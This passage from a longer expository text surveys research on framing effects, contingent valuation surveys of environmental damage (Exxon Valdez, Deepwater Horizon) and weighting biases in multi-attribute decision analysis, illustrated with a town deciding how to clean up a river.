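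But leakage explains the disease problem less well. Both programmes are framed the same way, so a hopeful tone should help both equally. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown why describing outcomes as lives saved would suggest that the sure programme is better.

### "At least 200"

Another explanation is that the usual wording describes the sure programme incompletely. Of the 600 people, the first version gives the fate of only 200 and the second of only 400. Some readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The risky programme is described completely, so it can't be read this way. These readers would expect the sure programme to save more people than the risky one in the first version and fewer in the second, so they would be right to choose the sure programme in the first and the risky one in the second.

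DeKay's experiment limits how much this can explain. Some participants read complete descriptions of both options, such as "200 people are saved and 400 people are not saved". Others read about only the good side or only the bad side of each option.

| Facts in the descriptions | Chose risky option, gain wording | Chose risky option, loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Usual wording | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| Both sides of both options | 25.0% | 34.9% |
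| Facts favouring the sure option for gains, and the risky option for losses | 11.3% | 82.3% |
| Facts favouring the risky option for gains, and the sure option for losses | 62.0% | 20.7% |

Complete descriptions reduced the gap from 23.7 points to 9.9, so the "at least" reading can explain at most about 58% of the usual effect. It may well explain less, because complete descriptions also stop one option from sounding purely good or purely bad. McKenzie and colleagues add that people show the same attitudes to risk in gambles for money, where few would hear a sure win of $240 as "at least $240".

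Several earlier studies had found no framing effect when the options were completely described, but they typically had fewer than 100 participants. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, had found an effect with only 97 participants. In the new experiment, 477 people chose between completely described options, and the effect was statistically significant in three of the four scenarios.

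DeKay suggests that the remaining gap comes from differences in tone. "Some people are not saved" sounds milder than "no people are saved", even when both appear in a complete description. A model that includes this difference predicted a remaining effect about 39% as large as the usual one, close to the 42% in the table. DeKay estimated the model's key number from the same data and had not registered the model in advance, though it also did well on the two earlier samples.

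The bottom two rows of the table show why leaflet writers need to be careful about which true facts they include. The selection of facts changed people's choices far more than switching between gains and losses did, and could even reverse the usual effect. Prospect theory does not explain this because it does not specify what people infer about facts a description leaves out.

### Earlier questions and neighbouring options

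The order of a survey's questions can change people's answers even when the options are described in the same way. In a 1948 American survey that Hyman and Sheatsley reported, interviewers asked whether the United States should admit reporters from communist countries and let them send home the news as they saw it. A little over a third of people said yes when this question came first, but nearly three quarters did when they had just answered whether the Soviet Union should do the same for American reporters. The earlier question had brought fairness to mind, and many people evidently cared enough about fairness to apply it.

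People's valuations also depend on whether they judge options together or separately. Christopher Hsee (1996) asked what people would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the smaller and $20 for the larger, while people who saw both offered $19 and $27. Anyone can see that a cover is torn, but few buyers know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a second dictionary also gives buyers some idea of what else is on the market. Similarly, a resident who reads only about the wetland plan can't tell whether restoring 50% of river habitat is good.

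### Error around a value, or no value at all

A psychophysicist treats a framing effect as bias in a measuring instrument, like the effect of naming one plan first. The effect shrinks when the plans are described completely, which supports this view, since a better instrument should have less bias. An experiment by McKenzie and colleagues also supports it. They showed people both versions of a slightly altered disease problem, and only about 20% changed their choice between versions, though some of the others may have remembered their first answer and stuck to it.

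Slovic, whose view fits the decision-analytic tradition, counts framing effects as evidence that people build preferences while answering. Query theory describes how that might happen. People consider one option first, and the reasons they recall early make later ones harder to recall. According to *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025), frames alter the order in which people think of reasons. When experimenters controlled that order, the effect of the frame on choice fell from *d* = 0.92 to 0.39, which shows that much of the effect passes through the reasons people recall first. But a psychophysicist could reply that people have a real preference and a faulty search of memory biases their report of it.

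McKenzie and colleagues offer a reading between these two, in which people have real values that are too imprecise to rank every pair of options. They imagine someone who scores options on two attributes and cares between two and three times as much about a point on the first as about a point on the second. This person should prefer scores of (5, 5) to (4, 6), since one point on the first attribute is worth at least two on the second. But their values don't determine whether (5, 5) is better than (4, 7.5), where the trade is one point for two and a half. If one description leads them to pick (5, 5) and another leads them to pick (4, 7.5), neither choice conflicts with their values.

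This reading fits the disease problem particularly well. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors has no reason to prefer either. The options in DeKay's four scenarios were balanced in the same way. Experimenters balance options to reveal attitudes to risk, but people's basic values also give them least guidance when the options are balanced. A framing effect of 24 points between balanced options is therefore weak evidence that wording would move as many people if one programme saved 200 lives and the other saved 20.

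### What to do when two frames disagree

Suppose that a majority of residents choose dredging when the council describes miles of safe fish, and a majority choose the wetland when it describes miles of unsafe fish. The council could decide that one wording is correct and ignore the other. This is sometimes justified. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions to make together. In one they could take a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of $1,000, and in the other a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most popular combination, with 73%, was the sure gain and the risky loss. Only 3% chose the opposite combination. Adding up the outcomes gives:

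- **Popular combination:** 25% chance to win $240, 75% chance to lose $760
- **Unpopular combination:** 25% chance to win $250, 75% chance to lose $750

The unpopular combination is $10 better whatever happens. When another 86 people saw the totals, all of them chose that combination. The totals are the better frame here because they show a difference that people had missed and plainly care about.

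The disease problem has no such hidden fact, and Tversky and Kahneman admit that it isn't obvious which preference to give up. They suggest that people faced with conflicting frames ask themselves "What will I feel then?" and use the frame that best matches what they will experience. They also note that a frame can change the experience. A household may resent paying $120 a year if it is described as a loss, but accept it calmly as the price of a clean river.

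Economists have looked for more objective ways to identify choices that people could improve. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods: looking for specific misconceptions, asking people how confident they are, and checking whether the same pattern of choice appears in a related task where it is objectively a mistake. In experiments on risky choice, the methods identified different choices as improvable and had conflicting implications about which attitudes to risk were legitimate. A council that used one method to choose between wordings might therefore have chosen differently using another.

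Averaging the answers avoids having to choose a frame but, like counterbalancing, works only if the two biases are equal and opposite. DeKay's figures make this doubtful. Average support for the risky option across the gain and loss columns is 36% with the usual wording, 30% with complete descriptions, and 47% and 41% in the bottom two rows. If the biases in every pair of frames cancelled out and left one true figure, these averages should be about the same. The council would still have to choose which pair to average, and that choice could change the result by as much as 17 points.

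It could instead show each resident both wordings and ask them to reconcile their answers. Evidence is mixed on Kahneman and Tversky's belief that people want to correct such contradictions. Frisch (1993) asked people who had changed their choice in the disease problem whether the two versions deserved the same answer. In one experiment 69% said yes, and in another 47% did. McKenzie and colleagues had people rate how lean some minced beef was, described once as "85% lean" and once as "15% fat". The ratings differed for 45% of people. When they saw the two descriptions side by side and could revise their ratings, 15% of all participants did so, mostly to make them equal. Arguments for and against consistency then persuaded only another 2% to change their ratings.

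Asking residents to reconcile their answers is still useful because it separates those who misread a sentence from those who stand by both answers. The second group may be drawing a sensible inference from the wording, as some of the beef raters probably were, or they may be torn between two goals. In the disease problem, these goals are ensuring that some people survive and preserving the chance that everyone does. An interviewer can ask which explanation applies, but cannot count on getting a single ranking.

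### Counting only the choices that hold

The economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed relying only on comparisons that survive every frame. Let *C*(*X*, *d*) be the set of options that a person would be willing to choose from a menu *X* under a condition *d*, such as a particular wording. They write *x* P\* *y*, meaning that *x* is unambiguously chosen over *y*, when

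*y* ∉ *C*(*X*, *d*) for every situation (*X*, *d*) in which *X* contains both *x* and *y*.

The rela­tion *x* P\* *y* means that the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. If people would choose something from any menu, this relation cannot run in a circle. If *x* P\* *y*, *y* P\* *z* and *z* P\* *x*, a person offered all three could not choose any of them, since each would be ruled out by another. Inconsistent choices can therefore still yield a usable, if partial, ranking.

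Suppose that the town can also leave the river alone, and that a resident makes these choices under the two wordings:

| Options on offer | Choice under "safe miles" | Choice under "unsafe miles" |
|---|---|---|
| Dredging, wetland | Dredging | Wetland |
| Dredging, leave alone | Dredging | Dredging |
| Wetland, leave alone | Wetland | Wetland |
| All three | Dredging | Wetland |

The resident never leaves the river alone when either plan is available, so P\* ranks both dredging and the wetland above leaving it alone. But the resident chooses dredging under one wording and the wetland under the other, so P\* does not rank either plan above the other. This is different from finding them equally good, because then making dredging a dollar cheaper would be enough to settle the choice, whereas this resident might go on switching.

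The method never produces a preference that people don't have, but it can leave the council with very few rankings. A ranking must hold under every wording, so adding wordings can only remove rankings. If the council included leaflets as selective as the descriptions in DeKay's bottom two rows, hardly any close comparison would yield a ranking. Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to discard choices that rest on a misunderstanding of the options, which can restore some rankings. But the analyst must then judge which choices are mistaken, and the three methods of Bernheim and colleagues disagree on that judgement.

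The council could reasonably discard answers to a leaflet that mentions lost jobs for only one plan, and keep the answers to both accurate descriptions of the fish. If most residents then had the pattern in the table, the council could rule out leaving the river alone, but could not claim that residents had chosen between dredging and the wetland.

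## Can better surveys repair direct questions? The dispute over pricing nature

A council that gets different answers from different wordings could try to write a better question. Economists have worked on this for decades with contingent valuation, which surveys people on what they would pay for a good that nobody sells. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson, 2012) reports that they had carried out thousands of these surveys in more than 130 countries by 2012. Few other direct questions about unfamiliar goods have had so much money depending on the answers, or so many paid critics.

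### Why the courts wanted a price

Some losses from an oil spill are easy to price. A court can multiply a fishing fleet's lost catch by the market price of fish. But people who never planned to visit the coast may also care about the damage. Economists call what the coast is worth to them its passive-use value, and almost none of it can be inferred from what they buy. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) knew of no method except contingent valuation that could provide information about this value.

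The 1989 appeals court ruling that gave these surveys legal standing also let government trustees claim passive-use losses, as long as they could measure them reliably. In March of that year, the tanker Exxon Valdez had spilled oil off Alaska. The state funded a survey, which estimated that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid another such spill. A separate estimate put the lost recreation in Prince William Sound at $4 million. According to Carson, who led the economic part of the government's assessment, Exxon saw the survey results and settled for about $3 billion. About $2 billion of the settlement was Exxon's spending on response and restoration and only $1 billion was for damage to natural resources, so it matches the survey estimate less closely than the totals suggest.

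The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 then required the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to issue rules for assessing such damage. Exxon had meanwhile sponsored research that found contingent valuation unreliable. NOAA asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether it could use the method.

In a typical survey, an interviewer describes the damage, a government programme that would prevent a repeat, and a tax that would pay for it. Some surveys then ask for the most the household would pay, while others ask for a vote for or against the programme at a stated price. Since a vote shows only whether a household's limit is above or below that price, researchers give different prices to randomly chosen groups and estimate the spread of values from how support falls as the price rises. The Exxon Valdez questionnaire had 39 pages, plus maps, photographs and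 show cards.

### Many more lakes for a little more money

Toronto residents said they would pay only slightly more to clean up all the polluted lakes in Ontario than those in one small part of the province. *Valuing public goods* (Kahneman and Knetsch, 1992) made this pattern, called embedding, central to the debate. People value a good much less as part of something larger than on its own. In an extreme case that Kahneman and colleagues cite, people would pay $85 for protection from oil spills off Alaska when asked about that alone. When people first gave a sum for environmental protection in general and then divided it up, they allotted $0.29 to the same protection.

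William Desvousges and colleagues asked people in a shopping mall what they would pay for nets over oil ponds in which migrating birds drowned, and varied the number of birds the nets would save. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds a year, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. That is 4 cents a bird for the smallest number and about a twentieth of a cent for the largest, so an official who needed a value per bird could be wrong by a factor of 90.

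Economists summarise such results with the scope elasticity, which for two quantities *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ and the corresponding payments *W*₁ and *W*₂ is

*e* = ln(*W*₂ / *W*₁) / ln(*Q*₂ / *Q*₁).

An elasticity of 1 means that payments rise in proportion to quantity, and 0 means that they don't change as quantity changes. The elasticities below are calculated from figures in Kahneman and colleagues' work and in Baron's (1997) *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*.

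| Good | Quantity multiplied by | Payment multiplied by | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds saved | 100 | 1.10 | 0.02 |
| Wilderness areas protected, yes/no vote | 57 | 1.34 | 0.07 |
| Wilderness areas protected, open question | 57 | 1.57 | 0.11 |
| Reduction of risk from chlorinated water | about 600 | 4.0 | 0.22 |
| Road injuries prevented | 3 | 1.29 | 0.23 |

Low elasticities are not irrational in themselves. Someone might care a lot about having one unspoiled wilderness and very little about having a second. Peter Diamond and colleagues tested this with an adding-up test, which requires that

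*W*(A and B) = *W*(A) + *W*(B, given that A is already protected),

apart from a small allowance for the money already spent on A. People offered little more to protect three wilderness areas than to protect one. But other people, told that one or two areas were already safe, offered as much for the next area as people had offered for the first. If each area is worth $30 on these terms, three should be worth about $90, yet the answers for all three together stayed close to $30. People had not simply had enough wilderness.

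Carson objects that the test is hard to run because respondents have to imagine that they have already received and paid for the first good. In one experiment, students failed a similar test with coffee and pizza, so a failure doesn't show that a good is too unfamiliar to value. The experiment also shows that the price of a bundle is a poor guide to the prices of its parts, even for familiar goods.

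### Paying, accepting and refusing

When a company damages something the public owns, the correct measure of the loss is the least compensation people would accept for it. To avoid inflated demands, surveys nearly always ask instead what people would pay to prevent a future accident. The two sums often differ widely. Gregory and colleagues count this against contingent valuation because they think economic theory predicts only a small difference.

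Carson replies that the prediction holds for changes in the price of ordinary goods but not for a fixed quantity of a public good. A resident with $3,000 to spare can pay no more than that to keep a lake, but could reasonably refuse far more to give it up if nothing they could buy would make up for the loss. The gap is also about as large in real transactions as in surveys, and prospect theory predicts it because people weigh losses more than gains. So the gap alone is weak evidence that people lack a value for the lake. It is still a serious problem for a court, because asking people what they would pay, which gives the smaller sum, may undercompensate the public.

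Other people give no usable figure, like the 35% in the air-quality study who refused to name a sum or answered zero although they valued cleaner air. Arrow and colleagues list several reasons people might vote against a programme they value: the tax seems unfair, the agency seems incompetent, or the oil company ought to pay. Researchers can ask people why they voted as they did and exclude the protest votes. But if they exclude too many, the remaining sample may be mostly people with a special interest in the subject.

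### Why the quantity matters so little

Defenders of contingent valuation mostly blame insensitivity to scope on poor surveys, and the bird study is a good example. Its three versions described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. Carson thinks many professional ecologists would have answered much as the respondents did. When Michael Hanemann repeated the study in the same kind of shopping mall, with 1% of the population at risk in one version and 10% in the other, people offered significantly more to prevent the larger loss.

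But insensitivity to quantity also appears in studies without this flaw. The wilderness survey in the table used the yes/no format that many economists prefer, and its answers were no more sensitive to quantity than answers to an open question. People who voted yes or no even put a higher value on one area than on three areas that included it.

Kahneman and Knetsch proposed that people were buying moral satisfaction. Someone who gives $20 to charity may feel about as good whether the charity saves one lake or fifty. Baron reviews several tests of this idea, which give it little support. In one, experimenters explained that the programme's size was fixed and that it would go ahead if more than half of the respondents were willing to pay their share. This made clear that nobody was making a donation, yet answers were no more sensitive to quantity. Ratings of an issue's importance are also insensitive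 to quantity, although they involve no giving. The road-injury results in the table are also hard to explain as moral satisfaction, because they concerned a safety device for the respondent's own car.

By 1999 Kahneman and colleagues favoured a more general explanation. A question about drowning birds makes people picture one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, and how they feel about that image determines their answer. The number of birds has little effect unless something draws attention to it. The researchers concluded that it was naive to expect better instructions to remove the problem.

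Gregory and colleagues instead give the same explanation as for the 34 causes of death, that people don't hold such values in money. People learn to think of groceries in terms of prices, but nobody learns a price for a clean lake. This would explain why the overall level of payments is so easy to shift. But it can't fully explain insensitivity to scope, because ratings of importance are also insensitive to scope and don't involve money. The two accounts fit together fairly well, since people could judge a typical bird rather than the whole flock and then not know how to convert that judgement into dollars.

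### The panel's conditions

Arrow and colleagues took the anomalies seriously but did not reject the method. They recommended face-to-face interviews with a random sample, careful testing of the questionnaire, and a vote on whether to pay a stated price instead of an open question about how much people would pay. Interviewers should remind people of similar undamaged places and of other things they could spend the money on, allow them not to answer, and ask the reasons for each vote. Researchers choosing between designs should use the one likely to give the lower value. The panel also put the burden of proof on the survey's designers, and would treat a survey as unreliable if its answers varied too little with the size of the damage.

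Surveys that met these conditions could give estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point" for a court, which would then hear other evidence. The panel expected people to overstate what they would pay, as they had in studies that compared hypothetical with real payments. In a study of two Montana rivers, for example, more people offered a hypothetical contribution than gave real money, though those who gave contributed roughly the same amounts as others had offered hypothetically.

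According to Carson, the median ratio of hypothetical to real payments in laboratory comparisons since then is 1.35. Carson doubts that this applies to a good survey, in which people believe that their vote may influence the government and that they would have to pay the tax. They then have every reason to vote according to whether they want the programme at that price. Surveys worded like actual ballot measures have predicted the votes well, which supports Carson's view.

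For goods that people use, survey values can also be compared with values inferred from behaviour. Visitors' travel costs reveal something about the value of a lake, as house prices do about the value of clean air. Gregory and colleagues report that early comparisons agreed to within about 50% either way. Carson and colleagues later collected 616 comparisons from 83 studies and found good agreement. Survey values averaged 89% of the values inferred from behaviour, with a correlation of 0.78, although Carson notes signs that authors and journals had selected which results to publish. But people have experience with these goods, such as fishing trips, and so are most likely to have articulated values for them. The courts most needed answers from people who will never see the place, and these comparisons can't test those answers.

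Carson counted 30 tests of scope in which separate groups had offered significantly more for a larger good. In two big surveys, one on pollution off Los Angeles and one on a conservation zone in Australia, people offered almost twice as much for the larger good. Kahneman and colleagues were not persuaded by the Los Angeles result. The smaller programme helped two obscure species of fish, while the larger one also helped the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon. People who thought only about the most appealing species would also have offered more for the larger programme.

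These tests refute the claim that respondents always ignore scope, but they don't settle how much more people should pay for a larger good. If a test checks only whether payments rise with the size of the good, surveys will pass even when payments rise far too little to give a value per bird or per mile of river.

### The Deepwater Horizon survey

In 2010 an explosion on BP's Deepwater Horizon rig led to the largest marine oil spill in American history. The government's trustees commissioned a survey that followed most of the panel's advice. Researchers spent more than three years developing it, and interviewers questioned 3,656 adults face to face, with a response rate of 48%. They described the injuries, said another spill would occur within 15 years, and asked respondents to vote on whether to pay a one-time tax for a programme to prevent the same harm. Some respondents heard about oiled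 marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips, while others also heard about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

| One-time tax | $15 | $65 | $135 | $265 | $435 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted for, smaller set of injuries | 52.2% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| Voted for, larger set of injuries | 57.7% | 48.8% | 38.0% | 34.6% | 28.1% |

Support falls with each increase in price and, at every price, is higher for the larger set of injuries. *Putting a value on injuries to natural assets* concludes that these votes are consistent with economic decisions and would support spending at least $17.2 billion to prevent such injuries.

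The calculation behind that figure is simple. With the larger set, 57.7% would pay $15 and 48.8% would pay $65, so 8.9% would pay at least $15 but not $65. The researchers count these people at $15, the least they would pay, and do the same at every step:

(15 × 0.089) + (65 × 0.108) + (135 × 0.034) + (265 × 0.065) + (435 × 0.281) = $152.

The published average is $153 per household, or $17.2 billion across 112.6 million households. The average for the smaller set of harms is $136, so a long list of additional harms, including dead dolphins, raised the value by one eighth. The $17 difference has a standard error of about $9, so the survey narrowly passed its scope test.

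Of the $152, $122 comes from the 28.1% who voted yes at the highest price, $435. If the researchers had stopped at $265, the same votes would have given about $105 per household and a total near $12 billion. The $17.2 billion figure is meant to be a lower bound, and testing higher prices could only have raised it. It is a lower bound if the people who voted yes at $435 really would have paid that much, but it may not be if some of them were ignoring the price and voting to protect the Gulf.

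Whitehead (2024), in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, describes another survey, which included some very high prices. A respondent had an estimated 36% chance of ignoring the price, and allowing for this halved the estimated willingness to pay.

BP settled in 2016 for $20.8 billion, of which $8.8 billion was for natural resources. The negotiations are confidential, so nobody outside them can say how much the survey mattered.

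### The argument since then

BP, like Exxon before it, paid for research, which McFadden and Train (2017) published as a book of criticisms, *Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*. In one chapter, a survey fails the adding-up test. Whitehead, who had worked on a damage survey for the state of Florida, replies that the survey passes under other statistical methods. Whitehead also criticises the data, in which one key estimate of $434 has a confidence interval from $234 to $2,062. But with an interval that wide, the survey was very unlikely to fail the test under those other methods, so passing it is only weak evidence for contingent valuation.

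Another chapter reports that 27 of 59 studies of passive-use value failed scope tests that compared separate groups. Whitehead disputes some of the grading and cites a study that was marked as a failure although its abstract reports a pass. Even with some corrections, the results would still be mixed.

Better presentation may help. In *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, Chung (2025) showed people the Amazon rainforest either through a virtual-reality headset, in a warm, humid room scented like wet soil, or as a video on a tablet. Participants then valued programmes to protect 20% and 50% of the forest. The scope elasticity was 0.59 with the headset and 0.58 with the video, so people offered roughly two thirds more for two and a half times as much forest. Both elasticities are much higher than any in the earlier table. But each participant valued both programmes, so the difference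 in size was hard to miss. The 1993 panel had advised against this kind of test because it forces people to be consistent.

The preferred yes/no question also has problems. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, analysed 120 sets of votes from 51 articles. In 22% of the comparisons between prices, support was higher at the higher price. Much of this may be chance, since each price was put to only 71 respondents on average, and the percentage in favour therefore had a standard error of up to 6 points. A harder problem is that estimates of willingness to pay depended on the method used to calculate them. The average estimate, in mixed currencies, was 332 by the lower-bound method used for Deepwater Horizon and more than 1,000 by some of the others. The same methods all gave between $18 and $21 when applied to tidy textbook data.

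Official advice has become more detailed without ending the dispute. *Contemporary guidance for stated preference studies* gives recommendations meant to be more comprehensive than the panel's and to reflect two decades of later research. Contingent valuation remains controversial despite thousands of studies, according to OECD guidance, which cites the economist Jerry Hausman still calling it "hopeless" in 2012. Researchers are also looking for new ways to reward honest answers, and *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences* (2026) reports a field test of one such method for a public good. These rewards can stop people who already have a value in mind from misreporting it, but they can't help those who have none.

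### A river clean-up described in full

Poor descriptions do not seem to be the whole problem with direct questions. Fischhoff (1997), in *Eliciting Environmental Values*, tried complete descriptions of a river clean-up and a proposed energy tax, using a framework that specifies every part of the transaction. Citizens took an active part and asked sensible questions about the additional analyses that the researchers gave them, but their answers were sensitive to only some of the things that should matter. Fischhoff thought the results on quantity were inconsistent with several of the usual explanations.

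*Embedding Effects* (Fischhoff and colleagues, 1993), an earlier experiment on cleaning up rivers, suggests that asking people to choose between programmes works better than asking them to name a sum. People who chose between two clean-up programmes responded to the amount of river, while people who named a sum showed no detectable response to it. Baron points out that the researchers didn't test whether the two groups differed from each other, and that comparing two programmes is a different task from voting on one programme at a stated price. The result therefore does little to support the panel's preferred format.

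The panel noticed that market researchers are better at estimating relative demand than absolute demand. It suggested fixing values for a few standard spills and asking people only to compare new spills with them, as Kahneman and colleagues also suggested six years later. Careful design has corrected misleading descriptions and gets many people to take account of price and quantity, but it has not given them a stable rate of exchange between nature and money. The river town's council could therefore put more trust in a well-described choice between dredging four miles and dredging eight than in an average of what residents say either would be worth.

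## Does breaking a choice into parts remove the bias?

Decision analysis also needs a rate of exchange between nature and money, which it gets from swing weights. When the quantity being weighted changes, the weight should change too. This is the same test that gave surveys so much trouble.

### Weights that stay put

In the river analysis, the resident rated the swing in household bills from $200 to $0 at 40, compared with 100 for habitat and 20 for jobs. If the analyst had stopped the range at $120, since neither plan costs more than that, the swing would be three fifths as large and its rating should fall to 24.

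| Range of bills | Rating of the cost swing | Dredging (Plan A) | Wetland (Plan B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $200 | 40 | 0.6625 | 0.6375 |
| $0 to $120 | 24 (full correction) | 0.625 | 0.597 |
| $0 to $120 | 30 (partial correction) | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| $0 to $120 | 40 (no correction) | 0.5625 | 0.604 |

The plans tie at 30, so the resident has to make more than five eighths of the correction to keep dredging ahead.

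Most people would correct their weights too little. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, lists earlier results on an index that is 0 when people leave their weights unchanged and 1 when they correct them fully. Two studies, including *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, averaged 0.34. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, direct ratings of importance scored 0.12 and swing weights 0.62. Tradeoff weights, for which people change one attribute until it offsets a change in another, scored between 0.63 and 0.78. If the index is roughly the share of the correction that people make, swing weights would leave the river plans almost tied.

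Monat accepts that errors of this size leave many rankings unchanged. The danger is greatest when the options hardly differ on something people care about. Monat imagines a buyer who gives price 70% of the weight and is choosing among cars at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the analyst spreads that $200 difference across the whole scale and the buyer keeps the same weight, the cheapest car wins with 7 points out of 10. The most expensive comes last with 3, although it has the best fuel economy, performance and style.

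When people weight an attribute, they may have their own range in mind. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had students weight the features of apartments and of sites for natural gas plants, and found that the weights barely changed when the ranges did. A student who already knows what apartments cost has little reason to change the weight on rent because an experimenter changes the list. Monat therefore recommends scales that run from the worst to the best level the person can imagine, along with plain ratings of importance. But *The Effect of Attribute Ranges* also tested weights based on an intuitive range and found them no better than the others.

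Gregory and colleagues' rule that the range must stay fixed prevents contradictions within one analysis. But the weight could still be wrong, because a resident who rates a $200 swing at 40 might have given the same 40 to a $400 swing.

Judging whole options does not avoid the problem either. In *Measuring value tradeoffs*, Baron (2000) asked 53 people about imaginary shopping trips. Their answers implied that an hour of travel was worth about $16 when they were buying a $90 CD player and about $29 when buying a $270 television. An hour is worth the same on both trips, but people seem to have judged savings as a proportion of the price. Their ratings of whole purchases also shifted with the price level. Baron suspects that many of these failures, including the flat answers in surveys about road injuries, come from a tendency to give the same answer whatever the question.

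### What goes into the tree

Weights also depend on how finely the analyst divides the objectives. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) studied this in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*. According to Morton and Fasolo, when an objective is split, its parts together tend to get more weight than the whole did.

*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* explains this by supposing that people start with equal weights for all the branches and adjust too little. Suppose the resident's stated weights are a mix of four fifths their own weights (0.625, 0.25 and 0.125) and one fifth equal weights. With three branches, the wetland leads by 0.663 to 0.643. If the analyst then splits habitat into fish and birds, and each plan scores the same on both as it did on habitat, dredging leads by 0.655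 to 0.650, although the resident's values have not changed.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that the early experiments relied on averages over large groups, which tend towards equal weights and don't describe any individual. Later work still found a problem, and *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* proposes that people's numbers mainly reflect how they rank the objectives, not how much more one matters than another. A resident who ranks fish first and birds second might rate them 100 and 80, without considering whether the two should add up to the 100 that habitat had before it was split. Habitat's share of the total weight would then rise from 62.5% to 75%.

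Bond and colleagues found that people miss many of their own objectives, and an objective that nobody mentions gets no weight. The analyst's checklist helps, but some residents may tick an item because it sounds respectable. The checklist can also bring back the splitting problem. If it has five items about wildlife and one about bills, residents who start from equal weights will give wildlife too much weight.

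People may not score the branches of a tree independently, either. They often decide whether something is good or bad overall and then score each criterion to match, and Morton and Fasolo knew of no evidence that breaking a choice into parts prevents this. Gregory and colleagues hoped to remove anger at a polluter by cutting off the branch for blame, but a resident who hates the factory may also exaggerate the harm to fish, birds and beaches, and that exaggeration would remain.

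### Attempts at repair

One possible remedy is to ask about each tradeoff from opposite directions. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) had 336 people compare apartments by rent, commute and distance to the shops. Suppose someone has to say how far the rent must fall from €1,500 to be as good as cutting the commute from 15 kilometres to 5. If their true answer is €1,200, the commute should get a third of the weight of the full €900 range of rents. If they start at €1,500 and stop too soon, at €1,300, it gets only two ninths.

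The most important attribute did get a higher weight when it was the yardstick than when the least important attribute was. A method that combined both sets of answers gave it a weight in between. This result is encouraging but doesn't show that the combined method removes the bias, because a compromise between two answers will usually fall between them whatever the true weight is. With three attributes, the combined method also gives the least important one exactly the weight it had under one of the two original methods, so it can't correct that weight.

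Baron instead had people repair their own contradictions. In one experiment, 63 people compared side effects of cancer treatment. Someone who judges 50 weeks of nausea to be half as bad as 100 weeks, and 100 weeks of nausea to be 60% as bad as 100 weeks of nausea and fatigue together, should judge 50 weeks of nausea to be 30% as bad as the combination. When someone's three answers were not consistent in this way, buttons appeared for raising or lowering each one. People had to click until the answers agreed, but could choose which to change.

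The researchers assumed that halving the length or the probability of a side effect should make it half as bad. People's initial comparisons with the more serious condition implied a ratio of 0.526, and their corrected ones implied 0.505. People made larger changes when the buttons pointed towards the right ratio than when they pointed away from it, so the buttons alone don't explain the improvement.

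In a second experiment, 58 people compared conditions such as deafness in one ear and a splint on the hand. When they judged each pair separately by trading off lengths of time, their answers typically disagreed by a factor of 2.8. This fell to 1.9 when they tried again with three related questions shown together, and to 1.5 when the computer suggested figures, which they could ignore. On the logarithmic scale that Baron used, more than half of the improvement came without any suggested figures. Some of the rest may have come from people copying the suggestions.

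In *Improving Preference Assessment*, Carlson and Bond (2006) tried to settle people's reactions to product features before they made a choice. Some students first read a list of possible features, for example that backpacks may be canvas, nylon or rubber, without learning which option had which feature. In the last of four studies, the students wrote their own lists. The researchers then varied an irrelevant factor.

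| What varied | Option counted | No preview | Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of dollars or clouds on the page | Cheaper backpack | 46.7% or 11.1% | 7.1% or 28.6% |
| Keep one booking or cancel one | Resort with moderate features | 64.2% or 44.1% | 63.6% or 60.4% |
| Inferior third hotel present or absent | Hotel that clearly beats it | 79.2% or 55.2% | 75.0% or 82.1% |
| The same, with self-written lists | Hotel that clearly beats it | 76.4% or 56.3% | 60.8% or 58.1% |

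The preview removed most of the differences, though the backpack study had only 68 students and its preview groups still differed by 21 points, in the opposite direction. In the third study, students who saw the list mostly chose the same hotel whether or not the inferior one was present. When the inferior hotel was absent, 82.1% of students who saw the list chose that same hotel, compared with 55.2% of those who had not seen the list. The list seems to have changed preferences as well as making them steadier. Students who wrote their own lists had preferences close to those of students who had seen neither a list nor an inferior hotel, so self-written lists may be safer.

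Training people in the method is a more ambitious remedy. In *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*, two oyster habitat managers practiced with someone else's values before working out their own preferences. Their weights appeared free of the prominence effect, but these two people might not have shown the effect even without training.

### Refusing to trade

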